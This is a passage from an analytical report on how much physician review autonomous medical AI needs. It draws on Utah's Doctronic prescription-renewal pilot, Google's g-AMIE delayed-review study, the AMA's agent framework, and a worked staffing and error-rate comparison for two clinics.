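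The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when a clinic uses it as authorised. This puts the cost of those errors on the company that controls the software. The arrangement doesn't cover a clinic that uses the system on the wrong patients or fails to book a referral, so even an autonomous system needs staff for follow-up.

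Other developers could follow. Hardian Health, a consultancy that sells advice to developers, urges them in *Clinician in the AI Loop* to gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can rely on an output without reviewing it. It names Skin Analytics as a company that has done so. Payment may also encourage them. In July 2026, Medicare proposed a separate payment track for 21 software services, including AI for retinal images, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The law firm warns that payment per use could increase spending without a clear link to patients' health, because each extra use costs the developer almost nothing.

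### Google's test of delayed review

A clinic that cannot spare a physician for the whole consultation may still have one who can review it later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Their system, g-AMIE, interviewed patients by text but could not give them individual medical advice. It then wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a treatment plan, which a primary care physician reviewed before any of it went to the patient.

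The researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who worked under the same restriction, in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Evaluators rated the AI's interviews, summaries and proposed plans more highly, and the final decisions after physician review were better too. Reviewing a case took physicians less time than a full consultation had taken in earlier research.

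The researchers say the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients without being allowed to advise them. The patients were actors, so none could get worse while waiting for the review. Delayed review could still suit the shared remote team described earlier, because one physician could work through cases from several clinics. It needs less physician time, but still enough to read the plans before signing them.

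### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing how to withdraw review in stages. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled renewals of about 190 drugs for Utah residents. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or label, and answer questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The system also checks a prescription database. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

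Under the original agreement, physicians would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after it went to the pharmacy, and from then on only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own and the state's approval before it can move to the next step. This is an improvement, because 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets would be little evidence that the system can safely renew blood thinners. But even if physicians found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 1.2%.

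In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter that called for the pilot's suspension and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. This assumes that the physicians would catch the AI's errors, which cannot be inferred from the fact that they reviewed its decisions.

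Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate. Because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

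The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem, the AI and both physicians could make the same mistake. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, now lists better record access and an independent evaluation among the pilot's improvements.

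An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, but said the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians disagreed with the AI's decision to pass a case to them in 31% of those cases, and considered it overly cautious when they did. The system could therefore probably save more work, but only by taking more risk.

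Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and patients keep their right to sue. But every renewal also names a licensed physician. The state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but patients can still sue them. Once the AI sends renewals without advance review, a physician could become a liability sink for prescriptions they have never seen, unless the company's insurance covers them too. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says that courts have not worked out the company's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

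In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing every renewal. Its first term ended in October, and any extension needed a new decision by the state. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

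Utah approved three more pilots in October. In one, an AI from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% a month. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules a patient out. The AI could meet the second requirement and still miss hard stops later. If ten of the first 100 patients had a hard stop and the AI caught all ten, its long-run miss rate could still be about a quarter. Planted cases with hard stops would measure the miss rate much faster than waiting for real ones.

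### The AMA's framework for AI agents

The AMA published its framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions on 13 October 2026. Its main principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", as Kallur reports. Under the framework, a clinic first identifies the task, the patients and the setting. It then looks for evidence that the AI can do this task for these patients, and considers what would happen if the AI failed. These findings determine what the AI may do and who supervises it, and the clinic assigns responsibility for the results. The clinic should regularly revisit the evidence and the AI's authority.

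Under this approach, an AI can gain authority for one task without gaining it for others, and can lose it if its performance declines. A year of safe allergy-tablet renewals would not entitle it to renew blood thinners. No single pass mark would suit every tool, because the evidence required should depend on how serious a failure would be. Since the framework isn't binding either, a clinic in a hurry could set a low mark. Publishing the mark before the test, as Utah does in its agreements, makes a low one harder to hide.

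Not all doctors welcome AI earning authority. In March, the American Medical Association (2026) received a resolution calling for model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said of the acne pilot that AI practising alone should meet the same high standards as humans, and that he doubted it could. Neither a ban nor a shared standard would give an understaffed clinic more reviewers, but a ban would stop vendors from presenting a nominal check as a real one.

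### One tool in two clinics

Suppose two clinics each receive 300 renewal requests a week and are considering the same AI. As in Utah, it recommends renewal in 72% of cases, or 216, and passes the other 84 to a clinician. Two thirds of the requests are for low-risk drugs, and the rest are for riskier drugs such as apixaban. Properly checking a recommended renewal takes four minutes, and handling a case the AI passes on takes eight. At each clinic, checking every recommended renewal and handling the other cases takes 25.6 hours a week, compared with 30 hours to handle all the requests by hand at six minutes each.

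The well-staffed clinic has 32 hours of reviewers' time. Checking every renewal uses 80% of it, the planning ceiling from the staffing estimate, whereas working by hand would use 94%. This clinic should use the AI for renewals and check them all.

The understaffed clinic has 20 hours a week, enough to handle only 200 requests by hand, so another 100 patients join the backlog. If it uses the AI and keeps a fifth of its hours spare, the cases the AI passes on take 11.2 of the remaining 16 hours, which leaves 80 seconds to check each recommended renewal. The clinic could instead properly check the 72 recommended renewals of higher-risk drugs, let the AI send the 144 low-risk ones, and audit a tenth of those. This takes 17 hours, or 85% of its time, which is a little tight but tolerable because most renewals can wait a day.

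If 1% of the recommended renewals contain a harmful error, proper checks catch 80% of them and hurried checks catch a third, the yearly results are:

| Plan | Hours a week | Missed errors, low-risk drugs | Missed errors, higher-risk drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed clinic checks everything | 25.6 | 15 | 7 |
| Understaffed clinic hurries every check | 16 | 50 | 25 |
| Understaffed clinic checks only higher-risk drugs | 17 | 75 | 7 |

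The selective plan misses slightly more errors in total than the hurried one, but far fewer of the dangerous ones. It is the better choice if errors with higher-risk drugs are, on average, at least one and a half times as harmful as errors with low-risk drugs. That seems safe to assume when the higher-risk drugs include blood thinners and the low-risk drugs include allergy tablets.

An understaffed clinic should still test the AI before letting it renew prescriptions without advance review. It can bring in remote reviewers to check the first 250 low-risk renewals in advance, which takes about 17 hours over two weeks. If 1% of renewals contain harmful errors, the reviewers should find two or three, and finding eight would be a strong reason to stop. The clinic also needs legal permission of the kind Utah gives, and a contract in which the vendor covers both the AI's errors and the physician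 whose name is on the prescriptions. Without these, it should check every renewal and accept fewer requests. In 16 hours a week, it could handle about 187 requests with the AI, compared with 160 by hand.

After that, the clinic would audit about 60 low-risk renewals a month. It could decide in advance to restore full review whenever a month's audit finds two or more harmful errors. If the harmful error rate stayed at 1%, this would happen by chance about one month in eight. If the rate rose to 5%, the audit would have about an 80% chance of triggering full review in the first month.
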